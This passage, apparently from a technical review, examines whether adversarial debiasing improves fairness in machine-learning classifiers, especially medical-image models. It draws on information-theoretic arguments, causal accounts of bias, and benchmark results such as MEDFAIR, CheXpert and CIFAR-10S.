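I(Y; X) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; X | R),

and harmlessness makes the last term zero. Someone who knows R therefore learns nothing more about Y from X, so P(Y | X) = P(Y | R). In other words, R determines the best possible prediction for each person. If R is also independent of A, then so is everything computed from R, including P(Y | X).

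An ordinary representation can keep only the information needed to predict Y, which is P(Y | X). Since P(Y | X) is independent of A, such a representation is already fair and contains nothing for debiasing to remove.

Requiring marginal independence therefore leaves predictions no worse only when the best predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a lender whose files determine repayment, this means that every group must have the same repayment rate. The proof also covers class-conditional independence if we replace "independent of A" with "independent of A given Y" throughout. The lender's R = Y is then fair and does not worsen predictions, despite the unequal repayment rates, but ordinary training finds it without an adversary.

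A related argument shows that if a model outputs P(Y | X), no method using the same inputs can lower one group's loss without raising another's, whether or not it removes information. A model's overall loss is the average of its losses in the groups, weighted by their sizes, and a model that outputs P(Y | X) has the lowest overall loss that the inputs allow. Lowering one group's loss without raising another's would reduce the overall loss further, which is impossible.

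A method could still help one group at another's expense. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the best prediction as a mixture:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A = 0) · P(A = 0 | X) + P(Y | X, A = 1) · P(A = 1 | X).

If X reveals the group, each person gets the best prediction for their own group, and no method can improve on it for anyone. If X contains no information about the group, everyone with the same file gets the same prediction, which is the average for both groups combined. Suppose applicants with a certain file repay 80% of the time in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and group 1 makes up a tenth of the population. The model predicts 0.75 for all of them, which is far too high for group 1. Giving group 1 more weight in training would improve its predictions and worsen those for group 0. An adversary would change nothing, because X contains no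 group information for the encoder to remove.

### Surplus information and small samples

Both proofs that debiasing cannot help assume that a normally trained model retains only the information needed for its task, but real networks often retain more. In the oedema comparison by Parikh and colleagues, compressing an ordinary model's representation could remove most of the information about sex while barely affecting the diagnosis, so most of that information was evidently unnecessary for the diagnosis.

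When a representation R contains group information that the prediction task does not need, debiasing can remove it without reducing accuracy, even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. This matters to a data holder who wants to release R, but it does not improve the hospital's diagnoses, because a well-trained prediction head already ignores information that does not improve its predictions.

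Jones and colleagues concede that an ordinary model trained on too little data may rely on sensitive information that has no predictive value, and that debiasing might then improve its predictions by narrowing the range of solutions. They question whether this matters for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets.

Many medical datasets are small, however, and a small sample can contain associations that don't exist in the population. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, and a hospital trains a model on ten sick and ten healthy patients. In about one in nine such samples, the share of men will differ between the sick and the healthy by at least 40 percentage points. The model may learn to treat sex as a sign of disease, and it will do worse on new patients from the same population. An adversary would discourage this mistake. With 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy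 patients, the typical difference is only about two points, so there is little to correct.

Other ways of restricting a model, such as stopping training early, can also reduce these errors. The adversary has an advantage over these methods only when chance associations with the group are a major source of error, and it must also learn from the same small sample.

### Tests on medical images

To test their result, Jones and colleagues trained image classifiers on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions and retinas. They tested eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute across five datasets, with five random seeds for each combination. In all eleven, adversarial training was about as accurate as ordinary training, or less accurate, for both groups. A class-conditional version showed the same trend.

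These results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. The researchers treated the unaltered datasets as unbiased. Their argument implies that debiasing has nothing to remove from unbiased data, so it need not reduce accuracy. The losses must therefore come from biases already in the datasets, side effects of adversarial training, or both.

Accuracy fell most where the group was hardest to recognise. Jones and Glocker report that a classifier can predict sex with an AUROC of only 0.64 from the retinal photographs in the PAPILA dataset, compared with 0.98 from the X-rays in CheXpert. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint group information is more entangled with signs of disease, so removing it damages the information needed for diagnosis.

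Dataset size is another possible explanation. According to *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), PAPILA has 420 images, the two skin datasets have about 10,000 and 16,000, and the two X-ray datasets have more than 200,000 each. So the attributes that are hard to recognise come mostly from the smaller datasets. Jones and colleagues also used the same adversary strength for every dataset, and a setting that suits X-rays may be too strong for a few hundred photographs.

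MEDFAIR, a larger benchmark, compares ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten medical datasets. Zong and colleagues searched 20 combinations of settings for each method and each pairing of dataset and attribute, then repeated the chosen combination with three random seeds. They trained more than 7,000 models in all. Three of the methods are adversarial: LAFTR; the method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, which has a separate adversary for each label; and Learning Not to Learn, which Jones and colleagues also used.

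The table shows each model's AUROC for the group on which it performed worst, in 9 of the 18 pairings. A lower average rank is better.

| Dataset and attribute | Images or scans | Ordinary training | LAFTR | Adversary for each label | Learning Not to Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), age | 222,793 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), sex | 222,793 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
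| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), sex | 370,955 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17k), skin type | 16,012 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Heart scans (OL3I), sex | 8,139 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Retinal photographs (PAPILA), age | 420 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Retinal photographs (PAPILA), sex | 420 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Retinal scans (OCT), age | 384 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
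| Lung scans (COVID-CT-MD), age | 308 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average rank among 11 methods, all 18 pairings | | 5.12 | 4.55 | 6.60 | 7.05 |

No method was significantly better than ordinary training, either for the worst-served group or overall. LAFTR raised the worst-served group's AUROC in nine of the 18 pairings and lowered it in the other nine. On PAPILA, that AUROC rose by almost seven points when the groups were defined by age and fell by almost eight when they were defined by sex. Changes this large on 420 images look more like noise than a reliable effect of removing group information.

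LAFTR's gain on CheXpert by age is harder to dismiss because that dataset is large. But SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps to make the solution more robust, scored slightly higher there (0.85) without using group labels. SWAD also had the best average rank for the worst-served group, at 2.79. Its results suggest that ordinary training could be improved in ways unrelated to hiding the group.

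The benchmark cannot rule out small benefits. With eleven methods and 18 pairings, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 3.6 places to be significantly different under the test Zong and colleagues used. Even SWAD's lead over ordinary training is smaller than that.

When Zong and colleagues chose among ordinary models by the performance of the worst-served group instead of overall performance, that group's AUROC improved significantly, with no significant loss overall. A study that selects its debiased model this way and its ordinary baseline by overall performance could therefore report a gain that debiasing did not cause.

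### Levelling down

A benchmark that reports only the gap between groups can hide losses in all of them. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) measured results for men and women separately on the CelebA photographs, averaging over 13 labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The table shows some of their results in per cent. The adversarial method started from a network that predicts all the labels together, while the other two methods started from a separate network for each label.

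| Method | Accuracy, better-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group | Higher true positive rate | Lower true positive rate | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one network | 93.7 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Adversarial training | 93.2 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary training, separate networks | 94.5 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.4 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
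| Added synthetic images | 94.6 | 90.4 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 15.1 |

Adversarial training made both groups worse off without narrowing the gap. The penalty reduced the gap by more than two-thirds, but only by making the model find fewer positives in both groups. Reporting only the gap and the overall accuracy, which fell from 92.5% to 91.1%, would make this look like a reasonable trade.

Zietlow and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), systematic error that remains however the training sample turns out (B), and error that depends on the particular sample (V). The gap between the groups' error rates on new data is then

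|(N₀ + B₀ + V₀) − (N₁ + B₁ + V₁)|.

A large image network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so B is close to zero. The analysis also sets N to zero, because most image datasets give each picture a single label and treat it as correct. The gap is then about |V₀ − V₁|, the difference in how well the model generalises to new people in each group. A constraint that requires equal error rates on the training data cannot reduce this difference in any useful way, because the training errors are already near zero in both groups. It can still disturb training enough to make the model worse for everyone. This can also narrow the gap, since a model that guesses at random has no gap between groups.

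This explanation applies to equal error rates, which a perfect classifier satisfies, but not to parity. When base rates differ between groups, even a network that fits every label violates parity. An adversary for marginal independence therefore still has dependence on group membership to remove, and removing it reduces accuracy as the base-rate bound describes.

A generator made the synthetic images in the table by blending existing photographs that shared a label. The images raised the accuracy of both groups by 0.1 to 0.2 points, although the true positive rates fell. This small gain fits the diagnosis, because more varied data help a model generalise. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their performance on the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group.

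Smaller models can level down as well. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the common practice of choosing models by maximising accuracy subject to equality between groups. Suppose a scan reader finds 80 of 100 sick patients in group 0 and 70 of 100 in group 1, using the cut-off that makes the fewest errors. The hospital could equalise the rates by finding ten more sick patients in group 1, but if this causes 25 false alarms, it adds a net 15 errors. It could also equalise them by missing ten more sick patients in group 0, and if this avoids four false alarms, it adds only six. Maximising accuracy subject to equality will therefore produce the second result. Both options satisfy the equality requirement, so a hospital that wants the first has to specify it explicitly.

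### Recent studies

Several chest X-ray studies from 2026 report the expected trade-off between removing demographic information and diagnostic performance. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reduced its measure of demographic structure in the representation by 59% compared with ordinary training, and average AUROC fell slightly. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) edited the images to hide sex and age. With moderate editing, a classifier could still recognise sex with an AUROC of about 0.80, and the average AUROC for 15 findings stayed within five points of the unedited baseline. A five-point loss would be considerable for a diagnostic model, especially when so much information about sex remains.

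Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a different kind of benefit. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the embeddings of CheXpert images, then tested the diagnostic model on patients who were not in its training data. Afterwards, age groups differed less in *underdiagnosis*, the rate at which the model calls patients with a disease healthy. But this gap can shrink because the model misses fewer patients in one age group or because it misses more in another, so we need each group's rate to tell whether anyone was better off.

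*Stride-Net* (2026) reports higher accuracy and smaller fairness gaps than ordinary training on chest X-rays. Its method combines an adversarial loss with a component that aligns parts of the image with the meaning of the disease labels. Adding this component improved both accuracy and fairness, so the gain over ordinary training does not show that removing group information helped. The result does not contradict the futility argument, which compares representations of the same input and does not rule out gains from outside knowledge or from a better way of learning the task.

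In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh and colleagues offer another explanation for earlier positive results. Most of the methods they tested failed to fully remove the demographic information, and they suspect that this incomplete removal had a mild regularising effect that produced the reported benefits. That would be consistent with the gains that are possible with small samples, but a direct test would need to compare the adversary with an equally strong restriction that does not depend on demographic group.

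Adding training data can improve performance for one group without reducing it for another. *FairGen* (2026) describes a generator of synthetic medical images for training. In one comparison, its images raised the AUROC for male patients, the group with lower performance, from 0.71 to 0.74 without lowering performance for the stronger group.

### When the loss is acceptable

Under the futility argument, any loss of information about Y is a harm. Someone who wants equal treatment rates may accept that loss because the rates matter more to them or because they distrust the recorded labels. Jones and colleagues take no position on whether equal treatment rates are a legitimate aim.

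Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, made such a trade for a model that recognises activities in photographs, such as frying or pedalling. After allowing for ordinary errors, they wanted its predictions to reveal no more about a person's gender than the true activities do. Adversarial training, added to a filter that keeps only the strongest visual concepts, reduced the excess gender information by 28% with a very small loss of accuracy. A user who cares about gender stereotypes in the output may well find that worthwhile, although no group's activities became easier to recognise.

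Zong and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on the decision. If a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds, giving one to a patient leaves fewer for others, so equality between groups is a natural concern. In diagnosis, finding a tumour in one patient does not make anyone else worse off, so they prefer to maximise performance for the worst-served group.

Philosophers have long objected to equality that benefits nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses this levelling-down objection and describes a rule that avoids it by requiring equality only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would have been without the requirement. If each group's benefit is the accuracy of its predictions, and ordinary training already makes those predictions as accurate as possible, the rule does not permit debiasing. It can permit debiasing if people also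 benefit from the decisions themselves, such as receiving a loan.

Levelling down also occurs outside machine-learning benchmarks. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs, so that the audience would better match the eligible population. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences the settlement measures but raised the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

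## When debiasing can help after a change in distribution

The futility argument applies when the biases are the same in use as in training. But suppose a hospital trains a model to read scans using records in which doctors often missed disease in women, then uses it where every patient gets a thorough examination. A model that learned to predict less disease in women will now miss cases, and debiasing might prevent this by making the model unable to recognise women. Whether debiasing helps in this way depends on how the bias entered the training data and how clearly the input reveals the patient's group.

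### Three ways for bias to enter the data

Jones and colleagues draw their three disparities as causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the graph without bias, the underlying condition C points to its features X_C and to the label Y, while group membership A points only to X_A. Each disparity adds an arrow from A. Jones and Glocker give a medical example of each disparity.

- **Presentation disparity (A → X_C).** Referral policies for ultrasound vary between places, so doctors in one place scan patients at a later stage, when the disease looks different.
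- **Prevalence disparity (A → C).** Unequal access to healthcare links race to the frequency of a disease.
- **Annotation disparity (A → Y).** A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in some languages.

If the bias will disappear after training, the desired encoder uses X_C and ignores X_A. An adversary can lead training to this encoder only if the encoder satisfies the adversary's constraint on the biased training data.

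We can check this with an example in which X_C is a single finding that appears on the scans of 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Each group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 are sick. We then bias the data for group 1 in one of three ways: we reduce the number of sick people to 100 (prevalence), record 100 of the 200 sick people as healthy (annotation), or let the finding appear in only 60% of the sick (presentation). The table shows the share of people with the finding, for group 0 and then group 1.

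| Bias | Everyone | Recorded as sick | Recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 26% / 18% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% |
| Annotation | 26% / 26% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 19% |
| Presentation | 26% / 20% | 90% / 60% | 10% / 10% |

Under prevalence bias, the desired encoder violates marginal independence but satisfies class-conditional independence. Under annotation bias, it satisfies marginal independence because the finding is equally common in both groups, but it violates class-conditional independence because the people recorded as healthy in group 1 include 100 who are sick. Under presentation bias, the desired encoder violates both constraints, so an encoder can satisfy them only by leaving out part of X_C.

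The result for prevalence bias requires accurate labels. If 5% of labels are wrong in both groups, the finding appears in 76% of people recorded as sick in group 0 but 64% in group 1, because a larger share of group 1's positive labels are mistakes.

### Deriving the constraint from the causes

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derived the right constraint from the direction of cause and effect. They call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if its prediction for each case would have been the same had A been different. No dataset contains both versions of a case, so they worked out which independence condition such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data.

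If the label causes the input, the predictor satisfies class-conditional independence. For example, a reviewer's star rating for a film shapes the text of the review. If the input causes the label, and A and Y share a hidden common cause, the predictor satisfies marginal independence. An example of an input causing a label is the text of a product review, which earns the review helpfulness votes. Disease causes the signs on a scan, so prevalence bias calls for class-conditional independence, as in the table. Annotation bias resembles the helpfulness example if an annotator chooses the label after looking at the scan.

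Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews by adding a penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. They note that an adversary could serve the same purpose. In one task, a language model predicted from a review whether the product had a "clothing" tag. The product's category affects the text, so the class-conditional penalty is the right one under the theory. The model was supposed to ignore the review's sentiment, which they tested by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The class-conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. The class-conditional penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed at test time.

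Satisfying the right constraint does not guarantee invariance. Suppose an encoder outputs the result of a fair coin toss for people in group 0 and the opposite result for people in group 1. The outputs have the same distribution in both groups, yet changing anyone's group would change their output. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a predictor can satisfy the independence condition and still be arbitrarily far from invariance.

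Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, proved that a model satisfying class-conditional independence keeps the same error rate when the mix of groups among people with each label changes, provided the overall share of positive labels and P(X | Y, A) stay fixed. This guarantee does not require invariance for each person. A model's error rate is a weighted average of its error rates for each combination of group and label. Under class-conditional independence, the error rate for a given label is the same in both groups, so the mix of groups does not affect the average.

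For example, suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a debiased model misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both sexes. Its error rate is 13% regardless of what share of the sick or the healthy are women. An ordinary model that treats being female as a sign of pneumonia might be wrong for 5% of sick women and healthy men, but for 50% of sick men and healthy women. If women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, its error rate is 9.5%, lower than the debiased model's. If those proportions reverse, its error rate rises to 45.5%.

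Makar and D'Amour also proved that the best model with this stability predicts from X_C alone. This model satisfies class-conditional independence, but it violates marginal independence when base rates differ. Their proofs assume that the disease looks the same in both groups, which excludes presentation bias. Their example of this bias is heart conditions that look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

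In Makar and D'Amour's experiment with chest X-rays from CheXpert, women made up 90% of the training patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones, so about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. They tested the models on six mixes of patients, some with the association between sex and pneumonia reversed. The model with ordinary training performed best on the original mix, but its performance deteriorated quickly on the others. A marginal penalty made the model depend on sex in the opposite direction.

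A class-conditional penalty reduced the dependence on sex but did not remove it, probably because the penalty was hard to estimate when a training batch of 64 images contained on average only two men with pneumonia. A more stable method was to weight the patients so that sex and disease became unrelated, then apply the marginal penalty to the weighted data. Each man with pneumonia counted 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times. This method performed best on the mixes least like the training data.

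### How clearly the input reveals the group

A model can treat groups differently only if it can tell them apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call the ease of doing so *subgroup separability*. The best prediction is a mixture of the groups' predictions, in which separability is the weight P(A = a | X) on each group's prediction. A bias in one group's labels therefore harms only that group when the group can be determined from X, but harms both groups, less severely, when X contains no information about group membership.

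Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker measured separability by training classifiers to predict the group from the image. The table shows the average AUROC over ten random seeds.

| Dataset | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | | | 0.891 |
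| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

They then relabelled 25% of the positive training cases in one group (Group 1) as negative. Depending on the attribute, Group 1 was women, people aged 60 or over, non-white patients or people with darker skin. For each dataset and attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels.

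Suppose a model trained on the original labels would give a patient in Group 1 a probability p of disease. The formula suggests that if the new model can recognise the group, it would give 0.75p, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it would miss patients with p between 0.50 and 0.67. If it cannot recognise the group and the groups are equally large, it would give 0.875p to similar patients in both groups and miss only those with p between 0.50 and 0.57.

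The results fit this pattern. When separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more for Group 1 as separability rose, while Group 0 was mostly unaffected. Models trained on the altered labels also encoded more group information when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two.

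Dataset size is again another possible explanation, because all six combinations above 0.9 come from the two large X-ray datasets.

A model also does not necessarily separate groups that are easy to tell apart in the images. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of a model's fine-tuning data. On MIMIC-CXR, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, although age is easy to predict from these X-rays. Across their datasets, the group's share mattered more when the groups were further apart in the model's representation.

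### Tests with three injected biases

Jones and colleagues also ran their medical-image tests on training data with an injected bias. They made three biased versions of each dataset by altering half of the positive cases in Group 1. They made the images less sharp for presentation bias, deleted the cases for prevalence bias, and relabelled them as negative for annotation bias.

They compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods. They used the method from *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) for marginal independence and the method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues for class-conditional independence. The experiment took 660 training runs, covering the same eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, four versions of the data, three training methods and five random seeds. All tests used unaltered data.

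The marginal adversary improved on ordinary training only under presentation bias with high separability, where it raised accuracy for Group 1. It brought little benefit under the other two biases, and where separability was low it made predictions substantially worse for both groups. The class-conditional adversary showed the same trends.

These results match only some of the causal graphs' predictions. As predicted, the marginal adversary did not help under prevalence bias, and the class-conditional adversary did not help under annotation bias. But each also helped little under the bias that suits it. The only gains came under presentation bias, where the desired encoder violates both constraints.

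The way Jones and colleagues injected the biases suggests an explanation. Suppose the groups are equally large, an ordinary model can recognise both the group and the loss of sharpness, and a patient in Group 1 has a 0.8 probability of disease according to the unaltered data. The table shows the probability that each model would ideally give this patient's unaltered scan.

| Injected bias | Ordinary model | Model that ignores group and sharpness |
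|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Annotation | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Under presentation bias, the ordinary model learns that sharp scans from Group 1 are less often positive, because half of that group's positive scans are blurred. The blurred scans remain in the data with correct labels, so a model that ignores sharpness gives the right probability even if it can recognise the group. The adversary therefore has to suppress only one artificial cue, the sharpness of the scan.

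Debiasing should help most with annotation bias, since hiding the group moves this patient from below a cut-off of 0.5 to above it. But the encoder would have to remove every sign of group membership, including the anatomical differences between men and women on a chest X-ray. Parikh and colleagues used probes to show that adversarial training can leave almost all of this information in place. Jones and colleagues chose the adversary's strength partly by checking that the adversary did no better than guessing, which is weak evidence of removal. Their results may therefore reflect incomplete removal rather than a wrong constraint.

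There was less to gain from debiasing under prevalence bias, because the ordinary model already gives the patient a probability above 0.5. Makar and D'Amour created a much stronger bias, with base rates of 79% and 5%. Deleting half of a group's positive cases lowers a base rate of 50% only to 33%. This may explain why class-conditional independence helped in their experiment but not in this one.

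### Coloured digits and grey photographs

Earlier studies of debiasing under a change in distribution had reached opposite conclusions. Kim and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. In training, each digit had its own typical colour with some random variation, while in testing the colours were unrelated to the digits. An adversary tried to predict the colour from the representation. The debiased network recognised the test digits about as well as a network given only greyscale images, and better than an ordinary network.

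The method also worked on photographs of pets. Kim and colleagues trained networks on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 75.0% with ordinary training and 90.3% with their method. The gain was smaller for faces. When networks trained on young women and older men had to recognise gender in older women and young men, the method raised accuracy from 59.9% to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to remove because it is unrelated to a digit's shape, whereas the features that reveal age and gender overlap.

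Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, found that adversarial training worsened results. They created CIFAR-10S by converting to greyscale some of the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In the training set, 95% of the images were in colour for five classes and 95% were grey for the other five. The test set contained every image in both forms.

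| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10S |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Adversary, trained towards a uniform guess | 83.8% |
| Adversary, gradient reversal with projection | 84.1% |
| Oversampling the rare combinations | 89.1% |
| Separate prediction heads for colour and grey images | 92.0% |

Jones and colleagues cite the contrast between such studies as a sign that the structure of the data and the shift affects whether debiasing works. But separability was high in both studies. The colour of a digit is obvious, and a linear classifier using the ordinary network's features could tell colour photographs from grey ones with 99.0% accuracy. The causal structure of the bias was also much the same, since both teams linked an irrelevant attribute to the label without changing which label was correct. This structure is closest to a prevalence disparity, for which marginal independence is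 the wrong constraint.

The results on CIFAR-10S are what we would expect from that mismatch. Even if an encoder recognised every object and ignored colour, an adversary could still guess from the object alone whether an image was colour or grey, and be right for 95% of the training images. Pushing the adversary's accuracy below 95% makes objects harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training blurred the boundaries between classes as well as the difference between colour and grey.

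The same conflict arises with the coloured digits, because a digit's typical colour can be predicted from the digit itself. But an encoder that uses colour also reveals how each image differs from the typical colour, while an encoder that uses only shape does not. A moderate adversarial weight may therefore push the encoder towards shape without destroying the information about the digit.

Ordinary training also left more room for improvement in the tests by Kim and colleagues than in CIFAR-10S. Every dog in their training set was bright and every cat was dark, so a network could rely on brightness alone. In CIFAR-10S, 5% of the images in each class broke the link between class and colour. The ordinary network was 89.0% accurate on colour test images, compared with 93.0% for a network trained only on grey images. Ignoring colour could therefore raise accuracy by about four points, which is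 less than the adversary lowered it.

Later tests cast doubt on the success with coloured digits. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024), Kim and colleagues' method performed almost the same as ordinary training, which suggests that its features still contained the bias. That paper proposes rival methods, so its version of the adversary may have had less tuning. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) compared several methods on another biased version of MNIST. All became less accurate as the bias grew, and nearly all were sensitive to the learning rate and other settings. On the CelebA photographs, Kim and colleagues' method correctly classified 82.8% of blond people who were not men but only 39.4% of blond men.

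Wang and colleagues also tested their methods on CelebA, weighting the test images so that men and women counted equally for each attribute, such as smiling. Average precision was 74.7% with ordinary training, 71.9% with an adversary, 76.3% with separate heads for men and women, and 77.6% with oversampling. Both methods that beat ordinary training used the group labels without trying to hide the group.

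### Which bias is it?

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that injected biases are unlikely to match the complexity of real ones. A network can ignore blur without losing the signs of disease. But if doctors diagnose one group later, the groups differ in the disease itself, and an encoder that hides that difference also hides how ill the patients are. So the gains under injected presentation bias may not carry over to real presentation disparities.

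A developer also has to know which bias is present, and the training data may not show it, as with the lender's repayment records. Suppose a finding appears on 200 of 1,000 scans in each group. All 200 patients with the finding have a positive label in group 0, but only 100 do in group 1. Annotators may have missed the disease in the other 100, or the labels may be correct and the finding may have a harmless cause in those patients. The records are identical either way. A model that ignores the group will find 100 missed patients in the first case but raise 100 false alarms in the second.

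*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) warns that biases which look the same in the data can need very different remedies. Jones and Glocker add that opposing causal explanations can always fit the same training data, so every method for reducing bias relies on assumptions from outside the data. In the example, doctors could re-examine the 100 patients in group 1 who have the finding and a negative label. Even then, somebody has to judge whether the difference between the groups is unfair or a real medical difference that the model should use.

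Testing whether debiasing worked requires unbiased data, and Jones and colleagues point out that anyone with such data could train on it instead of debiasing. This objection is weaker when unbiased data are scarce. With 500 verified scans, a hospital could measure an accuracy of about 85% to within three percentage points, but it could hardly train a large image network on them. It could also use the scans to compare the adversary with simpler methods, such as reweighting the patients or giving each group its own prediction head.
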